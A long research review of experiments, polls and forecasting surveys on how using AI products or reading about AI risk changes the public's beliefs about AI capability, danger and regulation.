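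Telling people about AI seemed to work where letting them experience it didn't, but this is weak evidence against Sutskever's view that descriptions don't get through, because the two were not tested equally. The comments were about what algorithms do to society, which is close to what the survey asked. Workers with the algorithmic boss learned only that a computer had given them a job. They never saw how it had reached its decision and learned nothing about what AI can do, so they had little to apply to the question of parole.

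The experiment also measured a different outcome from the British one. Whether an algorithm should hand out food stamps is a question about fairness and accuracy, and a person could answer no without finding AI dangerous. Still, the result suggests that people don't automatically turn an irritating experience with one AI system into a view on AI policy, so annoyance with a bad chatbot may not be enough to change support for regulation.

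### Less afraid because it failed

A much weaker study is interesting for its aim, which was to reduce students' fear of AI by showing them the limits of ChatGPT. Theophilou, Koyutürk and colleagues (2023) ran a two-hour workshop for 21 students aged 16 to 18 at a high school in Palermo, described in *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits*.

The students tried to make ChatGPT act as a personal teacher of the basics of democracy, one that asked questions and avoided long lists. The task was meant to show how poorly ChatGPT followed complicated instructions. The instructor then explained ChatGPT's limits and taught the students to write better instructions, and they tried again.

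On a seven-point scale, the students' average rating of AI as a practical threat fell from 4.17 before the workshop to 3.73 after it. Their rating of AI as a threat to what makes humans distinctive fell from 4.08 to 3.57. There was no comparison group, so the students may have given the answers they thought were expected after two hours of friendly instruction. Some of the answers also seem inconsistent, since students agreed much less that AI causes people to lose their jobs, but their agreement that AI will not replace workers did not change.

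The study can't show that the workshop worked, but it clearly describes the process that worries critics of weak public models, and presents it as a benefit. The students responded to a questionnaire statement about the long-term danger of AI after watching a 2023 chatbot struggle with a lesson plan. Responses to that statement alone did not show a statistically significant fall in fear. If watching the chatbot struggle did reduce their fear of AI in the long term, it did so because of a weakness that later models have largely lost.

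### Error or fair correction

The British result raises the same problem on a larger scale. The ten-point fall was an improvement if people were too afraid of AI before they used ChatGPT, but otherwise half an hour of using it for office work misled some of them about a serious matter.

If a person's belief that AI threatens humanity falls from 49% to 39% after the three tasks, Bayes' rule implies that what they saw would have to be about 1.5 times as likely if AI is harmless as if it is dangerous. A well-edited email is weaker evidence than that. In the earlier example of a single good conversation, the ratio was only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If anything, ChatGPT's success on the law school questions suggested that AI was more powerful than some participants had thought.

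However, the experiment reported only the share of people who agreed, which can exaggerate how much opinions changed. The questions had five possible answers, and a person who moved from "agree" to the midpoint counted as a full change of mind. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation is enough to lower the share who agree from 49% to 39%. So many people may have changed their minds a little, which is easier to defend than the claim that a few changed their minds completely.

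The wording matters even more, because the statement was about "AI" and didn't specify a system or a date. Ruth might agree with it while thinking of a film about killer robots, then disagree after an hour with ChatGPT because she is now thinking of ChatGPT. Both answers could be right. GPT-3.5 was no threat to humanity, and someone who had vaguely feared that it was has learned something true. But Ruth's opinion of the AI of 2035 may be the same as before, in which case the experiment changed how she understood the statement without changing her belief about the risk.

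The lower support for regulation is harder to see as a correction. The statement was that the government should limit *some* forms of AI, and a person can find ChatGPT useful for emails and still want limits on face recognition or autonomous weapons. The three tasks gave no evidence against such limits. Perhaps participants again had ChatGPT in mind and did not want to lose it.

The open-ended answers hint at a third possibility, that people had come to think AI was weaker. When asked what mattered most about AI and the labour market, the ChatGPT group wrote slightly more about the limits of current AI and slightly less about coping with job losses, though both differences were under two percentage points. Their attention to safety and ethics did not change. Haslberger and colleagues removed 37 of the ChatGPT group's answers because ChatGPT had probably written them.

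None of this can settle the matter, because the survey didn't measure what people thought the best AI could do and so didn't test the inference link. It would have helped a great deal to ask people how dangerous the chatbot they had just used was, and how dangerous the most capable AI would be in ten years. If they had become less worried only about the chatbot, the fall would look like a fair correction. If they had become less worried about both, they would have been drawing a conclusion about future systems from a model that provided very little evidence about them.

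### Why 2026 could be different

The result may not hold for more capable products. In 2023, ChatGPT users had to paste in text and copy out the answer, so it was natural to see it as a tool. An agent that reads an email, replies to it and books the meeting looks more like a colleague or a replacement. Similarly, Haslberger's team expects in the University of St.Gallen summary that people may come to see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely.

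A first encounter with ChatGPT was also more of a novelty in early 2023, and that experiment is hard to repeat now that more than a billion people use the product every week. Researchers looking for people without previous exposure would mostly find people who had chosen to avoid AI, and who might react quite differently. For everyone else, another half hour with the same chatbot would probably change their views very little.

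A few more recent experiments on other questions also bear on how using AI changes beliefs. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), people who had worked with AI on scientific ideas found it more useful than they had expected. They also became less hopeful about its efficiency, with the largest disappointments concerning speed and effort. A single session can therefore raise one belief about capability and lower another, and a single survey question about whether AI is "good" would miss both changes.

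How smoothly a session goes also seems to affect what users believe about AI. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment in which two groups used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, but one had a more awkward first task. Afterwards, that group's belief in the value of AI was about a third of a standard deviation lower than the other's, though it recovered faster during the second task. The researchers had not measured beliefs before the first task, so they could not check that the groups had started with similar beliefs. If the awkward procedure did cause the difference, some of what users believe about AI comes from how a product is set up, and a stronger model used with the same procedure might not impress them.

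*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a longer trial, in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned the topics and the form of the conversations, such as text or voice. They measured whether participants would rather turn to an AI or a human for support, and found that preferences shifted even among those who had not chosen AI support. Researchers could add a few questions about AI risk to a trial like this, at the start, at the end and some months later, with very little extra work.

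The next study from the same line of research as the British one will compare two kinds of exposure more directly. Haslberger's *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* outlines an experiment with 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. Participants will watch one video of expert predictions about AI and another that simulates an encounter with AI as a co-worker or a competitor. This comparison is fairer than the one on Mechanical Turk because both videos concern work. But people watching a simulated encounter are still being told about AI rather than using it, and the questions are about social policy.

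### The missing trial

The best test of the worry about weak public models would be the trial suggested in the opening section, with questions about danger added. It would randomly assign people a stronger or a weaker model. Searches found no such trial. *DeliberationBench* (2026) comes closest in form, because it randomly assigned people to discuss policy proposals with different AI models. But it was designed to measure how the models influence people's views on those proposals, so a difference between two models could reflect what they argued rather than how capable they seemed.

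Its designers did take one precaution that a future trial should copy. Half of their twelve topics were about relations between people and chatbots, and merely talking to a chatbot might change people's views on these, so they had the comparison group chat with an AI too, about travel. In a trial of strong and weak models, both groups would likewise use AI, and only the strength of the model would differ.

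The result would probably depend on the tasks. People who only wrote letters or asked about tax deadlines would hardly notice which model they had. The trial would need to include tasks that the frontier model can finish and the consumer model can't, with results a layperson can check, such as a working program or a fully booked trip. It could also give some people only easy tasks. If the stronger model changed beliefs only in the group with hard tasks, equal access would do little to change the beliefs of people who never try anything difficult.

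The experiment would also have to be larger than those of 2023, because comparing a strong model with a weak one should produce a smaller difference than comparing ChatGPT with nothing. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference on the question about humanity, it would need about 390 people in each group if the difference were ten points, about 1,550 if it were five, and about 4,300 if it were three. An AI company could run an experiment that large more easily than a university could, since it already decides which model each of its users gets.

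## Experiments in which people were told about AI

Researchers can give people an article about AI more easily than access to a stronger model, so the experiments in which people read about AI are larger and more recent than those in which they used it. But most of the articles warned of danger. Experiments with those articles can show whether a warning frightens people, but not whether a plain description of what frontier models can do would change what people believe.

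### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest of these experiments tested critics' claim that warnings of existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it, distract the public from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups.

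Hoes and Gilardi did not consistently find that reading about existential threats from AI distracted people from its present harms. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce this result.

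People who read the headlines about existential threats rated AI's capability of causing existential harm higher than the comparison group did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the difference was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, that 0.31-point difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

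The "capability" question asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, so it combined beliefs about capability with beliefs about risk. A participant could give a higher answer because she now thought AI was stronger, or because she now thought the same AI was more likely to do harm. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

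Some of the rise may not be specific to existential risk. In the first experiment, the same headlines, which concerned only existential threats, also raised ratings of AI's capability for present harms by 0.18 points. The corresponding rise in the third experiment was 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant after the correction. Grim news about AI may make people answer every question about it more pessimistically. If so, only 0.10 to 0.13 points of the effect would be specific to existential risk.

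### Tone and content

A warning's tone could matter as well as its content. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of describing AI as if it were human. Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the packets described models as thinking and making decisions, while the others described the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on losing control of AI, on jobs or on AI's effect on society.

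Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks, to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views. Afterwards they saw AI's impact on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about the impact on society were roughly 147,000 times more probable if views had shifted than if they had not. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change.

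The packet had less effect on beliefs closer to its subject. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers became more worried about losing control of AI, and it favoured no change in their overall expectations about AI replacing human work. So people may think worse of AI after reading an alarming article without changing their minds about what it will be able to do.

The result on safety testing is also less secure than the one on society. The researchers compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, and the questions about testing were different the second time, while the question about society stayed the same. If the later questions about testing invited more pessimistic answers, measured confidence would have fallen whatever people had read.

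### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the event changed people's answers.

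About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but only because the answer options were wide bands and the median answer moved up one band. Of the 89 respondents, 54 chose the same band both times.

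The rise averaged 12 points among people who had heard little about the subject, 10 among those with moderate familiarity, and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. The average among ten self-described experts fell by 4 points, but only two of them changed their answers. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have altered how much people thought they had known beforehand.

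The study had no control group, and the speaker helped write it. The audience was also unusual. Its average estimate before the talk was about 50%, whereas AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16% and a median of 5%. People who choose to attend a talk arguing that AI may kill everyone are probably more open to the idea than people who don't.

A controlled study on other topics makes the link with familiarity more believable. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues had people work with an AI to write a story about their own life after a cut in science funding or a cyberattack on satellites. In the first experiment, among people who knew little about science funding, those who wrote a story came to support it about a third of a standard deviation more than those who read a story by an expert. Among people who already knew more, the difference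 was close to zero.

### Experts who barely moved

But unfamiliarity may not be enough to make people persuadable. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Each read one of four short passages, and 87 continued to the questions that followed. Three passages, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned about advanced technology. Aschenbrenner's described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention extinction.

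Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was not statistically significant. Many of these experts were new to the arguments. For example, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Unlike most newcomers, they had the technical knowledge to challenge what they read. One objected to extrapolating from a graph because the historical trend in computer chips, if continued far enough, would produce impossibly small transistors.

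Field suggests that experts' worldviews are hard to shift, but the experiment was too small to establish this. With about 22 people per passage, it could reliably detect a difference between two passages only if the average change in people's answers differed by about 0.85 standard deviations. It could easily have missed the effect of a warning that moved experts as much as the headlines seem to have moved ordinary readers.

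### Answers people think researchers want

People who read an alarming article about AI and are then asked how alarming AI is can easily guess what answer the researcher hopes for. Some will give that answer, out of politeness or because they think the question tests whether they read the article. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It is most likely when people answer the same question before and after a one-sided message, because the repetition makes the purpose obvious. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience may have felt this pressure, though the poll was anonymous.

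The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of the subject, also used a similar design. Its paper *AI x-risk in the news* reports that median concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale after people saw an item from *The Economist*. The table compares this increase with the other results that can be expressed as a share of the scale.

| Study | What people read or heard | Compared with | Rise | Share of scale |
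|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, 1–5 scale | Five headlines on existential risk | People who read nothing | 0.25 to 0.28 points | 6% to 7% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, 1–10 scale | Five headlines on existential risk | People who read nothing | 0.31 points | 3% |
| Kestin and Soares | An hour of talk and discussion | Their own earlier answers | 6.4 percentage points | 6% |
| *AI x-risk in the news* | One item from *The Economist* | Their own earlier answers | More than 2.5 points | Over 25% |

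One magazine item probably did not change people's views four times as much as an hour with Soares. A demand effect could explain part of the difference, and so could the questions. The Observatory measured concern, which can rise even if people's beliefs about the risk stay the same. The Harvard audience also started from a high estimate, and most of those who knew the arguments well did not change their estimates.

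A control group helps only if its members feel similar pressure to give the answers the researchers seem to want. Hoes and Gilardi's comparison group read nothing, so it had no hints of what they wanted. Ashkinaze and colleagues dealt with this better by using two comparison groups. Their personal stories made a cut in science funding feel 0.80 standard deviations closer to people's own lives than writing about an unrelated topic did. The difference was less than half as large, at 0.36, when the comparison group had read a persuasive story about science funding, which could equally have hinted at the researchers' aims. Pressure to please the researchers may not explain the whole gap between the two figures, because the persuasive story probably had a real effect of its own.

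Another precaution is to ask later, in a different setting. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, which King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) attributes to Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, the expert comments still affected workers' answers to a later survey that seemed unrelated. This is the best reason to think that descriptions of AI can change people's beliefs as well as their questionnaire answers.

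### From worry to policy

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether expecting powerful AI sooner makes people worry more and ask more of government (*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, UC Merced, 2025). They divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions to arrive by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. The fourth, a control group, got no date.

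The earlier dates generally caused no more concern about job loss than the later ones. Taken together, the three texts raised concern but didn't change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Before ChatGPT existed, three experiments described in Zhang's *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) had similarly raised people's awareness of automation without increasing their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

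These results seem to be only weak evidence against the consequence link, from beliefs about capability to demands on government, because Menon and Zhang's participants hardly changed their beliefs about when jobs would disappear, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Only the 2060 text significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because that date seemed more credible. A reader in March 2024 who dismissed a prediction of mass automation by 2026 learned nothing from it about AI, so we can infer little from that reader's unchanged view of basic income about the effect of a real change of belief.

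*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans. It compared a control group with people who read a frightening, a hopeful or a mixed article about catastrophic risk from AI. The frightening article raised the share who rated the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, partly because its readers were more confident that regulation would work, but the difference from the other two articles was not significant.

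Johanna warns that the study tested too many things and was a first attempt. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the articles could have produced the differences. Still, the study suggests why its results differ from Menon and Zhang's. Making people more worried about AI may affect what they want done about AI without affecting what they think of the welfare state. Regulating AI responds directly to the danger that Johanna's articles described, while a basic income is a large and contested policy on which many people already had a view.

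In a message test from October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which warnings would get people to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn at random from 18, and had them choose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

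The test came from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They wanted to find out how to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. They take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But they spend most of their paper arguing that such messages don't work and that campaigners should talk about more familiar harms, and they present the test as confirmation.

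Their method also measures only preference between messages. One of the 18 messages has to rank last, even if all of them would persuade people or none would. A person could read about extinction, raise their estimate of the risk, and still say that a message about children's safety would do more to make them sign a petition. So the result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that warnings make people more afraid of the dangers they describe, but it suggests that raising that fear is an inefficient way to get people to act.

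### Showing what AI can do

None of these studies tested Sutskever's claim that seeing an AI do something is incomparable to reading about it. No published experiment seems to have shown a random group of people a frontier model at work and then asked them about the danger of AI. A few experiments are similar enough to suggest what would happen.

In early 2024 OpenAI published sample videos from Sora, its video generator, months before the public could use it. In a survey a few weeks later, US adults tried to tell such videos from real footage, and most misjudged five of eight clips, according to Variety's *Sora AI Videos Easily Confused with Real Footage in Survey Test* (2024). A company can therefore show the public an ability it isn't ready for without releasing the model. But the survey measured whether people could spot AI videos, not whether seeing them changed their beliefs about AI.

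Video does not always affect people more than text. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a study by international relations researchers, presented material as an AI-generated video, a long text with or without pictures, or a short text. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the video did not produce the strongest emotional response. A film of an AI at work might be more effective, because it would be evidence and not just an illustration. But people who watch a recording are still being told about AI, and companies choose which recordings to publish.

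What people learn from a demonstration depends on the task. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested how people judge an AI from its results on mathematics problems, with payment for accurate predictions. People expected tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too, so they learned a great deal when it succeeded at a task humans find hard or failed at one they find easy.

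This is sensible with people, since a student who can solve a hard equation can nearly always do simple sums. But an AI can succeed at tasks people find hard and fail at ones they find easy, so someone who sees a model prove a theorem may wrongly assume that it can also run a school office. Karpathy complained about the reverse mistake. An AI that can't say whether to walk or drive to a car wash seems too stupid for advanced mathematics, because a person who couldn't say would be. A free model's failure at a single easy task could therefore greatly lower someone's opinion of frontier models. Seeing a model do a hard task could correct that opinion, at the risk of overcorrecting it.

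People may also give an AI less credit than a person for the same record. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* reports an experiment in which 900 people saw the same sequences of right and wrong predictions, which the researchers attributed to a human forecaster, an AI model or a random device. A higher success rate raised expectations most when people thought the forecaster was human. Published test results might therefore change opinions of AI less than they should, even if readers trust the results.

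A demonstration that an AI is capable doesn't show how it would use its capabilities. A commenter on the forum post *Some have delusional optimism about [...]* distinguishes demonstrations that AI is capable from demonstrations that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Someone who thinks a truly superintelligent AI would reflect and become benevolent could still be unworried after watching a current model misbehave. Another participant in the discussion thought that no demonstration would persuade some people, and that what matters is how many decision-makers would be persuaded.

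An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities fairly cheaply. In Gabbiadini (2026), 138 people watched a short video and then answered questions about threat and anxiety. The video was either flawless or contained errors, and was presented as the work of either an AI or a human. To test Sutskever's claim, researchers could adapt this design by showing one group a frontier model completing a long task, giving a second group a written account of the same task, and showing a third group a consumer model attempting it. They would need far more than the 35 or so people per group in Gabbiadini's study, and would need to ask separately what people think AI can do and how dangerous they think it is.

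### How long the effects last

Almost all of these studies measured beliefs within minutes or hours of the message. Field did not check whether changes lasted, and Hou and colleagues leave open what happens with longer or repeated exposure. Noy and Zhang's participants lost their new worry and excitement about ChatGPT within two weeks of first using it, and the effect of reading a few headlines may well fade sooner. The shift in the Mechanical Turk experiment outlasted the session, but it concerned algorithms in government rather than catastrophe.

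Fading matters less if people hear the message repeatedly. Suppose an article raises a reader's rating of AI's danger by 0.25 points and half of any rise disappears each week. After two weeks without another article, only 0.06 points remain. But a reader who sees one such article every week will eventually be 0.5 points above the starting level just after each article and 0.25 points above it just before the next. In practice, the tenth article would probably move people less than the first, because they would already know most of what it reports. The Harvard audience and the science-funding experiment both fit that expectation.

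Repeated exposure also makes experiments harder to interpret. Nearly all American adults had heard at least a little about AI by February 2026, so a control group that reads nothing in the laboratory has still heard about AI elsewhere. Such an experiment measures the effect of one more article, which could be small even if years of news coverage had changed people's views a great deal.

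## What the public believes AI can do

If people judge the best AI by the consumer models they know, they are likely to greatly underestimate what frontier models can do. People with access to better models should be more accurate. Polls and forecasting surveys offer a rough check of this, though a trial would test it better.

### Better or worse than people

In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. 33% said better, 29% said worse, and 25% said about the same. Respondents rated AI highest on questions that need factual knowledge, where 44% put it above people and 18% below. On complex reasoning, 33% put it above and 28% below, which is close to an even split given the margin of error of about four points. On creativity, 25% rated AI above people and 37% below.

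These ratings look low given that frontier systems had by then done several things the average person could not. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* About two months before the poll, OpenAI announced that its internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In June, METR could not find the upper limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities with some of METR's hardest software tasks.

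So the 28% who thought AI was worse than people at complex reasoning were wrong about the strongest systems, at least in mathematics and programming. But YouGov didn't name a model, so these respondents may have been right about the AI they had in mind, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot.

Some of the answers probably weren't about AI's ability. The share of Americans who said AI thinks better than the average toddler was 45 points higher than the share who said it thinks worse. The two shares can't add up to more than 100%, so at least 27% did not say AI thinks better. Few of them can have believed that a toddler is more capable at practical tasks such as filling in a form. More likely, many of them don't regard what AI does as thinking. Others seem to have been expressing their opinion of politicians, since 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, 19 points more than said it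 thinks better than the average person.

### What people have in mind

In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that three in ten people thought first of chatbots when a pollster said "AI". Another 7% thought of images and videos, 6% of generative AI or language models, and 3% of search engines, while 4% gave a negative opinion instead of naming a technology. These were only people's first thoughts, but many of those who rate AI in a poll may not be rating a chatbot, free or paid.

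People who do think of chatbots often misunderstand how they work. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed a survey of 2,301 American adults from August 2025. When asked what a chatbot does as it answers a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. (Many chatbots can now also search the web, so the people who chose the database were not entirely wrong.)

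This misunderstanding could explain the ratings YouGov found. A machine that looks things up should be good at facts, mediocre at reasoning and poor at creative work. It couldn't prove a new theorem, because no database would contain the proof. Nobody has tested whether the people who think AI looks up its answers in a database are the ones who rate it low on reasoning, but a pollster could easily ask both questions.

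A survey suggests that people might also underrate AI because they think it would need feelings and perceptions of its own to do some kinds of work as well as humans. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports how 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults answered the same questions in May 2024. Most of the public thought AI would need such experience to match humans as a therapist or a judge, or at writing a complex book. The researchers were less likely to think so, and there was no task for which most of them did.

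The public's median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was 5%. Suppose Ruth, who uses a free chatbot, thinks that a judge must be able to feel and that AI almost certainly can't. She will conclude that no existing AI can judge as well as a person. Her conclusion doesn't come from using the free chatbot, and using a stronger model would give her no reason to change her mind.

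Both the researchers and the public gave a median estimate of 2050 for the year by which AI was as likely as not to have subjective experience. The public gave a higher chance that this would never happen, with a median of 25% compared with the researchers' 10%.

### Do heavier users rate AI higher?

Americans who told YouGov they use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to rate AI above people on all three kinds of reasoning. Using AI may correct an underestimate of its abilities, or people who already rate AI highly may use it more. Political party also complicates the comparison, because Republicans use AI more than Democrats do and were more likely to say that AI thinks better than most of the people on YouGov's list.

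Using AI may raise people's opinion of it, but it doesn't seem to teach them much about how AI works. In Mishra's analysis, 27% of regular users knew how a chatbot produces its answers, about the same as in the whole sample, and 44% thought it looks them up in a database. Regular users (49%) were also no more likely than non-users (52%) to know that AI makes things up. Frequent users did better on only one question about how AI works, which asked how it learns to write.

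How much people use AI also doesn't reliably indicate which model they use. A free user can talk to Luna all day, while a subscriber may use a frontier model only once a month. No published survey seems to have compared what free and paying users think AI can do, though pollsters would only need to ask which plan people have. There is much more data on the separate question of whether heavy users worry less.

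### Expectations in Sweden

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) asked Swedish adults what they expected from AI in the future. The survey invited a random sample of 4,046 people between June and October 2024, and 1,026 answered. Of the respondents, 82.6% thought AI would lead to major medical breakthroughs, typically within six to ten years. Only 28.4% thought it would lead to computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as humans, and they tended to expect this to take more than 20 years.

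The wording of the question makes the Swedes' opinion of AI look lower than it was. People had to choose between "will" and "will not", so someone who thought human-level machines were 40% likely would have chosen "will not". The machines also had to be able to do every job, including plumbing and nursing. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an easier target, AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, and their median year was 2050. The Swedes who expected human-level machines therefore had a similar timescale to the experts. The two groups differed mainly because seven in ten Swedes did not expect such machines at all, while the median expert gave the easier target an 80% chance of being met by 2100.

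More Swedes (33.9%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines that could do every job, so at least one in twenty must have expected the first without the second. These answers are consistent, because a machine could outwit everybody and still do some jobs badly, such as plumbing. But they complicate the consequence link, since some people apparently hold a fairly high risk belief without a very high capability belief.

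Fors Connolly and colleagues also sorted people by their pattern of answers. About 47% were optimists, 42% expected both large benefits and large harms, and 11% were sceptics who expected little of either. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly had 2.8 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, but their odds of being optimists rather than expecting both large benefits and large harms were not significantly higher.

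### Public and expert forecasts

The best comparison of public and expert expectations is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares 68 forecasts from the first three rounds. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of those forecasts and more in 21%, with no detectable difference in the rest.

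The typical gap was smaller than this suggests, because people within each group disagreed so much. If an expert and a member of the public are picked at random, the expert expects more progress about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. Careless answers don't seem to explain the gap, since members of the public with good forecasting records in other studies did not systematically expect more or less progress than those with poor ones.

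Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) greatly overstates the gap in its highlights, which say that experts expected AI to assist with 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. The experts' actual figure was 18%, which the report gives in its main text.

The table shows some of the forecasts. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000, and only one had been solved when LEAP asked about them. The forecasts for both sets of problems come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), and the one for eight-hour tasks comes from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

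| Forecast (medians) | Experts | Public | Public expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 50% | less |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2037 | less |
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20% | about the same | the same |
| Share of LEAP experts who in 2030 will call poor generalisation a serious limit of AI | 50% | 25% to 35% | more |
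| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% | less |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% | less |
| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% | more |
| The same share, 2040 | 25% | 15% | less |

Several of these forecasts are about adoption rather than capability. Someone can believe that AI can drive a taxi and still doubt that cities will allow many driverless ones. On questions about what AI can do, the public expected less of AI than the experts did in mathematics and long software tasks, but was more confident than they were that AI would overcome its problems with generalising to new tasks, noticing its own mistakes and acting in the physical world.

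That confidence may be partly an artefact of the question, which asked what share of LEAP's experts would call each problem serious in 2030. LEAP used the same format to ask about "rapid" progress, and the public's average answer (26%) was again higher than the experts' (23%). *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that respondents probably misread that question. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25%. Reporting that answer as a probability would wrongly suggest that they see a 25% chance of rapid progress. The LEAP team changed how it described the question, but maintained that the problem did not affect its main findings.

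The public seems to disagree with the experts more about how fast AI will improve than about what it can do now, and this may matter more than the average forecasts. In the drug forecasts, the public expected a larger share than the experts did in 2027 but a much smaller one in 2040. The experts expected the share to grow about sixteenfold between those years, while the public expected it to grow only sixfold. In the software forecasts, the two groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026, when the experts thought the best AI would manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success and the public thought 3 hours. But they were seven years apart on when AI would reach eight hours. This pattern fits Wagenaar and Sagaria's finding that people who continue a growing series of numbers tend to guess too low.

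The public also revised its expectations less than experts and superforecasters did. LEAP asked in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. There were several major releases in those nine months, so this is evidence against the idea that releases keep the public's expectations up to date. But people could reasonably think that this year's models have little to do with AI's effect on society in 2040.

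The public expected AI to help with fewer hours of work than LEAP's experts did, but was more likely than Pew's experts to expect job losses. In Pew surveys from 2024 that Stanford HAI reproduces, 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

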